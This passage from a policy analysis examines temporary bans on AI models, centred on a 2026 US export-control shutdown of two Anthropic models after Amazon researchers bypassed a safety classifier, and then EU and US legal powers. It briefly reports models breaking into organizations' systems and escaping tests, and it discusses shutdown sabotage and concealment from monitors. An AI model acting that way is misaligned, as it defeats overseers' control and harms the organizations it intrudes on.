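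T = √(2K/(λC))

With K = 10, λ = 0.1 and C = 5, the best term is √40, or about 6.3 weeks. This is slightly too long because λT only approximates the chance that evidence arrives. The exact condition, e^(λT) − 1 − λT = λK/C, gives 5.7 weeks.

| Assumptions | Best term, simple formula | Best term, exact |
|---|---|---|
| K = 10, λ = 0.1, C = 5 | 6.3 weeks | 5.7 weeks |
| Evidence arrives twice as fast (λ = 0.2) | 4.5 weeks | 3.9 weeks |
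| Evidence arrives a fifth as fast (λ = 0.02) | 14.1 weeks | 13.5 weeks |
| Reviews cost four times as much (K = 40) | 12.6 weeks | 10.5 weeks |
| The ban costs four times as much (C = 20) | 3.2 weeks | 3.0 weeks |

New models can shorten the best term. If a competitor releases an equally capable model that the order does not cover, the ban may prevent too little harm to be worth keeping. When such releases are as frequent as repairs, λ doubles and the best term falls to about four weeks. The regulator might extend the order to the new model instead, but that also requires a prompt decision.

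A difference of a few weeks in the length of the term matters fairly little. On the first set of figures, the combined burden of the reviews and the unnecessary weeks of the ban is 39 with a term of 5.7 weeks, 41 with a term of four or eight weeks, and 53 with a term of 13 weeks, which is about as long as ESMA's original terms. With a one-year term, it is about 220.

These results assume that the regulator waits for the next review. Suppose instead that the developer can ask for a review at any time and get an answer within a week. If its first application succeeds, the total cost is 15, made up of 10 for the review and 5 for the extra week. Each failed application adds 10, so this arrangement costs less than the best fixed schedule if the developer succeeds by its third attempt. The law could discourage weak applications by charging the developer for reviews.

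Orders could have longer terms if they could be lifted early, but some end date would still be useful. A small developer may be unable to afford the tests, or may have given up on the product, as Valneva did with its American vaccine license. It's also possible that only the regulator knows the reason to lift an order.

### Four rules for renewal

A legislature can make renewal harder in several ways, and it can combine them.

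| Rule | What it is meant to prevent | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic lapse | A ban that continues because nobody looks at it | A missed deadline releases a dangerous model |
| New evidence required | Renewal on the original grounds | The regulator cannot get the evidence it needs |
| Rising burden of proof | A long ban based on a weak suspicion | A serious but uncertain danger returns |
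| Cap on renewals | A temporary ban that becomes permanent by repetition | The cap arrives before any permanent rule |

Automatic lapse is the simplest rule, but letting an order expire by mistake can cause large losses. Suppose there is still a 50% chance that the harm is real when this happens. Each week without the order then adds an average loss of 45, which is the expected harm of 50 minus the loss of 5 that the ban would have caused. A two-week gap adds 90, more than twice the total loss from running the best schedule of reviews. The law should therefore require the regulator to start its review well before the deadline, and perhaps allow one extension of a few days to finish it.

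Requiring new evidence would have changed ESMA's renewals most. Suppose an AI regulator repeats its tests before each renewal. It initially estimates a 20% chance that a model is dangerous. Each round of tests would detect a real danger 70% of the time and never raise a false alarm. After one round that finds nothing, the chance falls to 7%. After a second, it is about 2%, which is below the 5% threshold, and the regulator should lift the order. If the tests detect a real danger only 30% of the time, it takes five such rounds to get below the threshold, so better tests shorten the ban.

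The requirement works badly when nobody can produce the evidence, as with the fentanyl class, because the regulator would have to let the order lapse without knowing whether it was still needed. A hosted model avoids most of this problem if the regulator can test it.

Under a rising burden of proof, the regulator might need only a credible danger for the first order, a substantial chance of harm for the second, and more than a 50% chance for the third. EU law instead allows ESMA longer renewals after the first two. The threshold in the formula for issuing an order depends on C and H, so time alone is no reason to raise it. A rising burden makes sense if the ban becomes more damaging, for instance because customers lose a service they cannot replace, or if legislators expect the regulator to renew by habit. But it could also end the ban on a model with a 30% chance of causing a disaster, just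 because the tests remained inconclusive.

A cap on renewals forces a choice between making a permanent rule and releasing the product. The cap worked for the FCA, but in the fentanyl case Congress kept extending an order that would have expired after at most three years under the ordinary law. An AI law should set a cap only if the regulator has a workable way to make permanent rules before the cap is reached. Otherwise the legislature will have to decide, and it may be no better prepared than Congress was in March 2020.

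## The 2026 order that took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department forced two frontier models offline in about a day, whereas ESMA had needed 199 days to ban binary options. The department used export controls, the laws that normally restrict sales of sensitive goods and software abroad. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the United States had never before used them to halt a commercial AI model already in wide public use. Although the order wasn't designed to be temporary, the government lifted it after 18 days.

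### The release and the warning

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both run on the same underlying model, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to approved organizations in Project Glasswing, its program for securing important software. Fable 5 was open to everyone, but a classifier (a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers) blocked requests for help with certain cybersecurity or biology tasks, and an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead. Customers could use Fable 5 on release day through Anthropic's API and the Amazon and Microsoft clouds, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases and Temporarily Suspends Claude Fable 5* (2026).

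The government knew about the release in advance. Anthropic says US officials and Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test the safeguards in the weeks before it. On 2 June President Trump had signed an executive order setting up voluntary government testing of new models, and officials regarded Fable 5 as the order's first test case.

Trust between the two sides was already low. Anthropic had given officials a list of 111 organizations that would receive an earlier version of Mythos, then added about 50 more. One was reportedly a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of links to China. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) also relays a report that the National Security Agency (NSA) was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

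Then researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon told Anthropic, and on Thursday 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent.

### Friday 12 June

| Eastern time | Event |
|---|---|
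| Morning | Senior officials meet to discuss the model |
| About noon | Officials ask to speak to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive |
| 1:00 p.m. | Officials give Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, according to a source at the company |
| 5:21 p.m. | The Commerce Department's letter arrives |
| About 10:00 p.m. | Users lose access |

Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that officials made the 90-minute demand by phone, more than four hours before the letter arrived. The letter took effect immediately, though some accounts treat the 90 minutes as a deadline in it.

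Amodei joined three calls with officials that day. He argued that the bypass was too specific to be a serious danger, and they urged him to withdraw the model voluntarily. A White House official said they had checked Amazon's findings with the NSA and felt they had "proof" (Cai and Haslett, 2026, *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours*).

In the letter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that "until further notice" it needed a license to supply either model to any foreign country or any foreign person. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that he threatened civil and criminal penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary.

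### Why a ban on foreign nationals became a worldwide shutdown

US export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country as an export, known as a "deemed export". The order therefore covered a French engineer in San Francisco as well as a customer in Paris. It also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees.

To comply without a shutdown, Anthropic would have had to know every user's nationality, which it had never asked for. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough because, as the R Street Institute points out, users can easily disguise their location, and location does not reveal nationality. The order allowed no time to build a nationality check, so Anthropic suspended both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

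The order's scope was also poorly suited to stopping misuse of the bypass. Even if Anthropic had been able to check passports, American criminals could still have used the technique, and any American could have passed the answers to someone abroad. A nationality rule makes more sense if officials were mainly worried about foreign spies.

A similar order might work differently next time because, according to the law firm HSF Kramer, Anthropic has since changed its privacy policy to allow it to collect data on citizenship and nationality.

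### Two accounts of the danger

The government argues that Anthropic put dangerous hacking abilities behind safeguards that failed, then refused to act. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, wrote that officials asked Amodei to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and reluctantly issued the controls after he refused. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, administration officials also say that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the underlying model's full cyber abilities.

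Officials may have had another motive. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites a source who said the White House suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. It is unclear which group it was or what evidence officials had, and Anthropic said officials never raised the matter in their talks about the bypass.

Anthropic argues that the bypass was narrow and gave attackers nothing new. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. All eight models that Anthropic asked to write the demonstration code could, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic also showed Amazon's findings to Katie Moussouris, a security expert, who said the researchers had asked the kind of questions defenders normally ask.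 A source close to Anthropic denied that the company had ever refused to fix anything.

Both sides agree that officials wanted the model offline on Friday afternoon and that Anthropic left it up until the letter came. They disagree about whether Anthropic refused to fix it. But nobody could have trained and tested a new classifier in 90 minutes, so a demand to "fix or withdraw" in that time amounted to a demand to withdraw. Anthropic's complaint that the first call contained no details is somewhat weaker, since Amazon had already shared its findings with Anthropic.

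Anthropic has published better evidence about the danger than the government, which has published no tests. Anthropic named the models it tested, so others with Amazon's report could repeat the comparison. However, the comparison covers only what Amazon's researchers obtained from Fable 5. A more determined attacker might have obtained more with a similar method, because the model behind the safeguards was more capable than the eight others. Anthropic had said in April that Mythos was too risky to release widely, so officials had good reason to take any weakness in the safeguards seriously. The need for more tests to settle how dangerous the weakness was gave officials a reason to restrict the model briefly while someone ran them.

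### How the models came back

Anthropic's technical staff travelled to Washington that weekend and met Commerce officials on Monday 15 June. By Tuesday the talks had reached an impasse. Officials were reportedly insisting on safeguards that nobody could bypass, which no developer knows how to build.

On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to a list of approved organizations, including their foreign employees, and to Anthropic's own foreign staff, but Fable 5 stayed offline. The list contained more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

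Mythos 5 returned first, although it had fewer safeguards than Fable 5. The government was in effect distinguishing between deployment channels, since Mythos 5 went to known organizations through a closed program, whereas almost anyone could open an account and use Fable 5.

Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, citing a new evaluation of "diversion risks", the risks of the technology reaching the wrong people (Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's services on 1 July and to the big cloud companies soon afterwards.

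Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. This was much less than the perfect safeguards officials had reportedly demanded. The company also made four commitments:

- to give officials early access to major new models and their safeguards, so that they can test both before release
- to tell officials quickly about serious bypasses and patterns of misuse
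- to provide staff and computing power for joint security research
- to work with the government and other developers on a voluntary industry standard

Anthropic also began drafting a scale of bypass severity with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would measure how far a bypass takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to find. If Anthropic's tests are right, Amazon's technique would score low on the first measure. A regulator could use a scale like this as part of a published trigger, though developers should not be the only people to set it.

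Mythos 5 remained restricted after the license requirement ended on 30 June. According to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*, Lutnick wrote in his letter lifting the controls that the model would stay limited to approved US organizations. Anthropic was still working with the government to restore access for its other partners, and no end date for the limit had been published.

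### What the shutdown cost and what it prevented

Customers lost Fable 5 for about 19 days. Anthropic said it had deployed the model to hundreds of millions of people, although many had probably not tried it in the three days before the order. Customers could still use Opus 4.8, a slightly older model, so for many of them the loss was small. Others had already begun to rely on Fable 5. Al Carns, a British member of parliament, said that hospitals, companies and researchers had been using it. Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued the government over its loss of access.

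The loss was probably more serious for cyber defenders. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports that about 200 firms had access to Mythos through Project Glasswing earlier in June, and many of them were not on the list of 26 June. Nearly 150 security leaders signed an open letter asking the government to reverse the order. In Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026), experts warn that developers who fear punishment may remove abilities that defenders need. This harm is plausible, but the evidence is mainly statements by people who wanted the models back. A count of the vulnerabilities that went unfixed during those weeks would be more convincing.

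Some problems continued after the models returned. Anthropic acknowledges that the new classifier blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that users also complained that Fable 5 now refused basic biology questions, though Amazon's bypass did not involve biology.

The order affected other developers too. On 26 June, at the administration's request, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners. Other countries renewed their efforts to depend less on American technology, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026). In a letter published by Sen. Schiff's office (2026), five senators pointed out that one Chinese AI company's share price roughly doubled after the shutdown. The increase reflects investors' expectations and doesn't measure how many customers switched.

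There is no public evidence that the order stopped an attack. If eight other models could do what Amazon got Fable 5 to do, the order prevented almost none of the harm from that technique, because an attacker could use one of them instead. The order is easier to defend if the same method could have unlocked more dangerous abilities, or if foreign spies were using Mythos.

The order's clearest benefit was the new classifier. Anthropic might have built it without an order, but Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) cites a source familiar with the administration's thinking who said the company first responded that this was "not a real issue". The order probably sped up the repair.

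The models could do harm. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that three of its models, including Mythos 5, had broken into the systems of three real organizations, in incidents going back to April (Rep. Casar's office). The models had gained unauthorized access to the internet in those cases, which a ban on foreign users would do little to prevent.

### Who assessed the risk

Jeffrey Kessler runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that administers export controls. He testified about the order to the House Foreign Affairs Committee on 14 July. S&P Global (2026) reports that he said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on "our evaluation of the risks" of distributing the model.

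When a committee member asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, Kessler replied that this work belonged elsewhere in the department, with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests frontier models. He confirmed that other departments had not reviewed the order, and said the law did not require such a review for this kind of letter.

His answer leaves it unclear whether CAISI assessed Amazon's findings before the order. CAISI had only about a day to do so, although the government could also have drawn on its pre-release tests. Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers have since tested both the original and the new safeguards and agree that they are "extraordinarily strong". If Anthropic's account is accurate, the government's own experts thought well of the safeguards that had prompted the shutdown. Strong safeguards may still be too weak for an exceptionally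 dangerous model, but the government should then have explained what level of protection it required.

Without a published finding, outsiders cannot tell which danger the order addressed. The new classifier dealt with Amazon's bypass, but not with possible Chinese access to Mythos or officials' doubts about Anthropic's choice of partners. The government might have lifted the order because the danger had passed, or because Anthropic had become more cooperative.

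### The order part by part

Using the six parts of an intervention power, the table compares the actual order with a lawful 30-day order limited to cyber tasks.

| Part | The order of 12 June | A 30-day order limited to cyber tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | No published standard | A written finding that the bypass gives attackers significant new help |
| Scope | Two whole models, for all foreign nationals | Named cyber tasks on Fable 5, for all users |
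| Procedure | About a day, with no detailed reasons | Equally fast, but the developer sees the evidence |
| Term | "Until further notice" | Ends on 12 July unless renewed |
| Renewal | No decision needed | New test results needed |
| Review | Private negotiation | A right to challenge the finding, and published reasons |

The order does well only on the speed of its procedure. On 18 June, four House members from both parties wrote to the department asking for its evidence and its criteria for restoring access (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). The five senators were still asking for public standards and an appeal process on 3 August, almost five weeks after the government lifted the controls. Kessler told Congress that he expected industry-wide rules to follow, according to *Export limits on Anthropic LLMs a step toward industry standards* (Swift, 2026).

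Giving written reasons need not have delayed the order much. The FDA suspended the Ixchiq vaccine the day after asking its maker to stop distribution, and the responsible official explained his reasons in a memorandum. The Commerce Department could have written a short finding on the Friday afternoon. The department would have had to specify whether the problem was the bypass, Chinese access or both, and Anthropic would have known what to fix.

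The narrower scope would have made the biggest difference. A block on cyber tasks applies to every user, so Anthropic would not have needed to check nationality, and customers could have kept using Fable 5 for most other work. Anthropic could not have trained a new classifier that night, but it could probably have made the existing one stricter, since it had already set it to block many requests that were likely to be harmless. Looking for a flaw to fix is much like looking for one to exploit, so a strict block would have sent a lot of programmers' ordinary work to Opus 4.8.

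Mythos 5 would have needed a different measure, because approved defenders use it for cyber tasks and blocking those tasks would amount to a ban. The weakness Amazon had found was in Fable 5's safeguards, so it did not justify taking Mythos 5 away from every approved user. If officials distrusted particular organizations, they could have suspended only those organizations' access.

The 30-day term would have changed the negotiations, though it would not by itself have brought the models back sooner. The government lifted the actual order 12 days before such a term would have ended. Under an order with no end date, a company has a strong reason to offer whatever officials might want, including things unrelated to the danger. Some of Anthropic's commitments, such as early testing, dealt directly with model safety, but its offer of computing power for government research had much less to do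 with Amazon's bypass. With a fixed term, Anthropic could have offered the repair and waited, and officials would have needed new evidence to refuse it.

A cyber-only order is weak because it relies on the same kind of safeguard that Amazon had just bypassed. If the bypass had been as serious as officials feared, a stricter classifier might have failed too, while Fable 5 stayed online. This risk is the best argument for what the government did. A law could address it by requiring government testers to attack the stricter block within a day or two and allowing the regulator to suspend the whole model if they got through.

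## Powers over AI models in current law and in bills

The Commerce Department shut down Fable 5 under laws written for other purposes. As the Atlantic Council points out, the United States has no clear, public process for restricting a privately developed AI model. The European Union has had such a process since August 2026, and a bill in Congress would create an American one.

### What the EU can demand from a developer

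The EU's AI Act gives duties to developers of "general-purpose" AI models, and further duties to developers of the most advanced models, which it classes as posing "systemic risk". Developers of these advanced models must assess and reduce that risk, and the Commission has been able to enforce this since 2 August 2026 (European Commission). Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply (PPC Land, 2026), but today's frontier models were released after August 2025.

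The European Commission's AI Office can start by asking a developer for documents. If the answers are insufficient, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can test the model itself or appoint outside experts to do so. It can demand access to the model, including the source code (European Commission's *Article 92*). Before August, it could only request access. When Anthropic was slow to share Mythos with EU institutions, a Commission spokesperson said the Commission would secure access, if needed, once its powers began (IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*).

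*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the detailed rules. Testers can ask for the weights, the servers that run the model, and every level of access that the developer's own staff have. They can also make the developer switch off logs of their activity, which makes it harder for the developer to learn the regulator's tests.

Under Article 93 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission may request that a developer comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It may request that a developer reduce a risk only after an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". A request for withdrawal need only be "necessary and appropriate", which is a vaguer condition for a more drastic measure, although a court would probably expect strong evidence.

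A developer may prefer to negotiate by offering to reduce a systemic risk, and the Commission can then make the offer legally binding and close the matter. That would at least produce a formal decision, whereas Anthropic's commitments to the US government came from private talks.

*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) puts the maximum fine for refusing a request at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Google's parent company, that would exceed €9 billion. But fines are slow, because the Commission must first send its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. It has five years to impose a fine, and each investigative step restarts that period, up to a limit of ten years. A developer willing to risk the fine could keep selling its model for a long time, so a regulator facing an emergency needs a faster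 power.

### An interim ban with no end date

The implementing regulation lets the Commission act faster by ordering urgent interim measures. This power was in the draft the Commission published in March 2026 and stayed in the final text of 20 July. Before it opens formal proceedings, the Commission can impose measures on a developer by binding decision, "including preventing a general-purpose AI model from being made available on the market". The regulation took effect on 10 August, eight days after the Commission's other enforcement powers did.

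The Commission can issue an interim order only if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the AI Act protects, and it finds, on a first look at the evidence, that the developer has broken the act.

The condition about risk suits AI well, because it can be met before anyone has been harmed. The requirement of a breach suits it less well. A developer might test its model carefully and meet all its duties, and an outsider might then discover a new way around the safeguards. ESMA or ASIC could restrict a financial product in a comparable situation without accusing anyone. The Commission would have to argue that the developer had failed to reduce a systemic risk. Since the duty is broad, it could often make that argument, but it would then have to dispute whether the developer was at fault while the model needed urgent attention.

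The regulation sets no maximum term for an interim order and no procedure for renewing it. It also does not require the Commission to open proceedings within a set time of imposing one. The EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, gives the Commission a very similar power but requires each interim order to last for a specified, renewable period.

The developer also gets its procedural rights late. The Commission raised the minimum time for a reply from 14 days in the draft to 21 days in the final text, but only for replies to the preliminary findings that precede a fine. The developer cannot see the Commission's file until it receives those findings. Under the regulation's wording, the Commission could therefore keep a model off the market for months before the developer saw the full evidence. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights gives the developer some protection.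 A developer might also argue that the Commission had no authority to create this power, because the AI Act provisions on which the regulation is based cover arrangements for evaluations and fines, and Article 93 does not mention interim measures.

### A separate power over apps

The Commission gained a second set of powers on 2 August, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation introducing AI Office's exclusive competence*. These powers cover AI systems, meaning finished products such as chat apps, while Articles 92 and 93 cover the underlying models. The AI Office now supervises most systems built by the same company as the model inside them, and systems that form part of a very large online platform or search engine.

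The text published by the Council of the European Union (2026) allows the Commission's AI Office to inspect company offices, order corrective action, and restrict or withdraw a system. If a developer's chat app broke the AI Act but its API did not, the AI Office could restrict the app alone. It can charge a company that disobeys up to 5% of its average daily income or turnover for each day of delay, which puts more immediate pressure on the company than a fine that might arrive years later.

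Before restricting a system, the AI Office must tell the national authority for each market where the restriction would apply. An outside company's product built on the same model through the API usually stays under national supervision. If a dangerous ability reached users through both kinds of product, the AI Office and several national authorities might therefore all have to act, unless the Commission restricted the model itself.

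These powers also depend on a breach of the act. The procedural rules are still unfinished. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the Commission published a draft on 12 October, took comments until 9 November and planned to adopt the rules by the end of the year.

### Four months of questions

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after its powers began. Borak (2026) reports in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that they went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of models with systemic risk also had to answer questions about their extra duties.

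The first serious cases concern AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic that broke into other organizations' computers. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the EU was investigating both companies, and that it was unclear whether the act covers a model that escapes from testing. An interim order barring a model from the market would do little about one that caused harm before its developer put it on sale.

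According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission asked the two companies in November for more information, including how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. Several civil society groups, joined by researchers and two members of the European Parliament, urged EU leaders to follow up with evaluations and, if needed, removal from the market and fines.

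The Commission may have decided that none of this was an emergency. But Anthropic disclosed its incidents on 30 July, and in November the Commission was still establishing how many had occurred. A regulator that needs months to learn basic facts will struggle to use an urgent power well. Staffing is probably part of the problem. Christoph describes the unit responsible for the most advanced models as small, and cites a recommendation by the think tank Pour Demain that the EU have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

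### Voluntary review in the United States

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a review of AI models before release but created no power to block a release. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) requires officials to develop classified tests of how well models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

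Developers of covered models can choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before they release the model to other trusted partners. They can also work with officials to select those partners. An earlier draft of the order allowed up to 90 days, while some in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

The order states that this part of it does not authorize mandatory licensing or clearance of new models. If government testers found something alarming in a model, they could warn the developer but would need another law to stop the release. Ten days after Trump signed the order, officials turned to export controls.

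The order gave officials until 1 August to design the framework for these reviews. They met the deadline, but the White House would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it (Constantin's *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026)). It was still unpublished on 10 September (CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026)). There are good reasons to keep the tests secret, but they don't apply to the rules on who decides, how long a review takes and what happens if a model does badly.

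The government had already gone beyond voluntary testing by then. In June, it asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to approved partners (CP24, *OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 rollout after Trump administration request*, 2026). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer" (McNeal, *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns*, 2026).

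Approving individual customers is close to licensing, which the executive order said it did not authorize. OpenAI was formally free to refuse the request, but the government had forced a competitor's models offline two weeks earlier, so the company had good reason to think that refusing might lead to an order. Like the FDA's request to Sarepta, this request worked quickly, and outsiders had no published finding to check.

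### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would give the homeland security secretary the power to shut down AI systems, acting through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. Representative Ted Lieu introduced it on 23 July 2026, according to the official House record. His published draft is dated 13 July.

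The draft covers AI systems developed with more than $100 million worth of computing power. It applies to companies that offer such a system through an API, a hosted service or something similar, and that earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. A developer that only publishes open weights would probably fall outside this definition. The secretary would have to update the definitions every year, taking into account how developers make their weights available, and might be able to include such developers that way.

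Each company would have to maintain the technical means to stop its system from running, cut off users, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down completely. It would have to report serious incidents within 15 days. In writing the detailed rules, the secretary must consider a graduated set of measures:

- slowing the system down or limiting access to it
- disabling or restricting one of its capabilities
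- suspending it or shutting it down
- moving services that depend on it to a backup or an earlier version

This list is sensible because it includes capability restrictions and a fallback that would protect customers. Requiring companies to build these controls in advance would also let them comply faster with any later order.

The trigger is the draft's main weakness. The secretary can issue an emergency order only after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred. There are four kinds:

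- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down
- unintended behavior that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage
- concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend

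A model that could help criminals attack a hospital would not meet any of these definitions until something had gone wrong. Amazon's discovery of a bypass in Fable 5, for example, would not have been enough. The draft mentions "credible risk" only in describing the controls that companies may have to build. The secretary could therefore require a company to have a switch for use when danger is credible, but could order the company to use it only after an incident.

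In other respects the trigger is too broad. It covers concealment without requiring a minimum level of harm, so a coding agent that hid one trivial error from a monitor might qualify. The secretary's order must be proportionate to the incident, which should prevent a shutdown in that case. But if concealment turned out to be common, the secretary would have grounds to act against almost any developer and could choose which ones, the kind of discretion that clear triggers are meant to limit.

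Incidents during red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave) or other structured testing do not count. Without this exception, developers would test less, because a bad result could bring a shutdown. But the exception also excludes the best evidence a regulator is likely to have before anyone is hurt. As in Europe, it is unclear how the rules apply to an agent that escapes from a test. The draft defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, so the secretary could argue that the exception ends when an agent escapes.

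The procedure is very fast. The secretary must consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence but need not give the company notice. The company must preserve the model's weights and records, warn users where practicable, and confirm that it has obeyed. Then the deadlines begin:

| Time after the order | What can happen |
|---|---|
| Within 48 hours | The company asks the secretary to reconsider, but must obey in the meantime |
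| Within five days of that request | The secretary decides, and silence counts as refusal |
| Within 60 days | The company asks a federal appeals court in Washington to review the order |

A company can therefore have an answer within a week. But because silence counts as refusal, the secretary can reject an appeal without giving reasons. The deadlines also run from the date of the order, so a developer that repaired its model in the fourth month would have missed all of them. Since the draft has no expiry date that would prompt a new review, the developer would have to rely on the secretary's willingness to reconsider.

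Disobeying an emergency order could cost $20 million a day, ten times the maximum for other violations. For a company that only just met the revenue threshold, 25 days of penalties at that rate would equal a full year's revenue from the system. The secretary must hold a hearing before imposing a penalty, though not before issuing the order.

The secretary would have to send Congress a report on each order, explaining the finding behind it, but the draft sets no deadline for the report and does not require its publication. The draft also exempts from freedom of information laws any nonpublic information that companies submit. Some secrecy is necessary in an emergency, but the public might never learn why a model became unavailable.

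If Congress does not pass the bill before its current term ends in early January 2027, a member will have to reintroduce it and could then change the trigger and add an expiry date.

### A 30-day order and a 90-day wait

Unlike the bill, the Atlantic Council author's proposal sets an end date. An order suspending public access to a model would expire after 30 days unless the government renewed it with new evidence. Before issuing the order, the government would have to make a written finding of "broad, ongoing harm". It would send the finding to the commerce and intelligence committees of both chambers within 48 hours.

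The proposal would also separate testing models from restricting them. CAISI, the government's testing center, would assess the danger, and the export-control bureau could act only on CAISI's written finding, so officials who wanted a model offline could not decide alone whether it was dangerous. The government would have to publish the capabilities that lead to a review, the level of danger that justifies an order, the notice period and the route for appeal.

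The author acknowledges that CAISI is underfunded and has no confirmed director, so it might not be able to produce a finding in a day. Companies might also share less with CAISI if the information could be used against them, which is why the author does not want review thresholds to depend on what they volunteer.

The requirement of ongoing harm is a bigger problem because, like the Kill Switch Act's trigger, it rules out action before anyone is hurt. The author thinks the restriction on Fable 5 might still have happened under these rules, but it is hard to see how officials could have found ongoing harm, since there is no public evidence that anyone had used the bypass in an attack. The "imminent hazard" test from American drug law, combined with the same 30-day term, would work better.

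In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposes mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the labs, and a government power to block risky training. This goes further than the request in June for a power to block dangerous models. Under the proposal, a developer that has a much stronger model would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one.

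The waiting period is temporary, but it is not a product intervention, because it would apply automatically to every large enough advance, without any finding that the model was dangerous, and would restrict what a developer does internally instead of what it sells. Its advantage is that it covers the developer's own use of a model, which may be dangerous long before release and which an order against sales cannot reach. But outsiders cannot easily see whether a lab is using a model in its own research, so the plan depends heavily on the evaluators inside the lab.

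A fixed wait can also be the wrong length. If tests settle the matter in three weeks, the rest of the 90 days is wasted. If they are still inconclusive after 90 days, the wait ends anyway unless the government uses its power to block. Someone would also have to decide what counts as a "much stronger" model, and developers would have a reason to release many small improvements to stay below that threshold. Some critics object to the whole plan because they think it would serve the leading labs.

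### State laws

Neither of the main state laws on frontier AI gives a regulator the power to suspend a model. California's SB 53, from September 2025, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. New York's legislature passed a stricter bill, the RAISE Act, which would have banned developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Before signing it in December 2025, Governor Kathy Hochul secured amendments that brought it close to California's law, which has no such ban.

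The reports could still be useful evidence for a federal order. A regulator that already had a developer's safety framework and a list of recent incidents would not have to spend its first weeks asking for them, as the European Commission had to.

A California proposal came closer to a temporary ban. In January 2026, State Senator Steve Padilla proposed banning toys with built-in chatbots for four years to allow time for safety rules. The ban would have applied to one deployment channel and expired unless renewed. But a legislature has to pass a separate ban for each product, which is too slow for frontier models, and four years is a long time given how quickly AI changes.

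### How close each power comes

| Part | EU, Article 93 | EU, interim measures | US executive order | AI Kill Switch Act, draft | Atlantic Council proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
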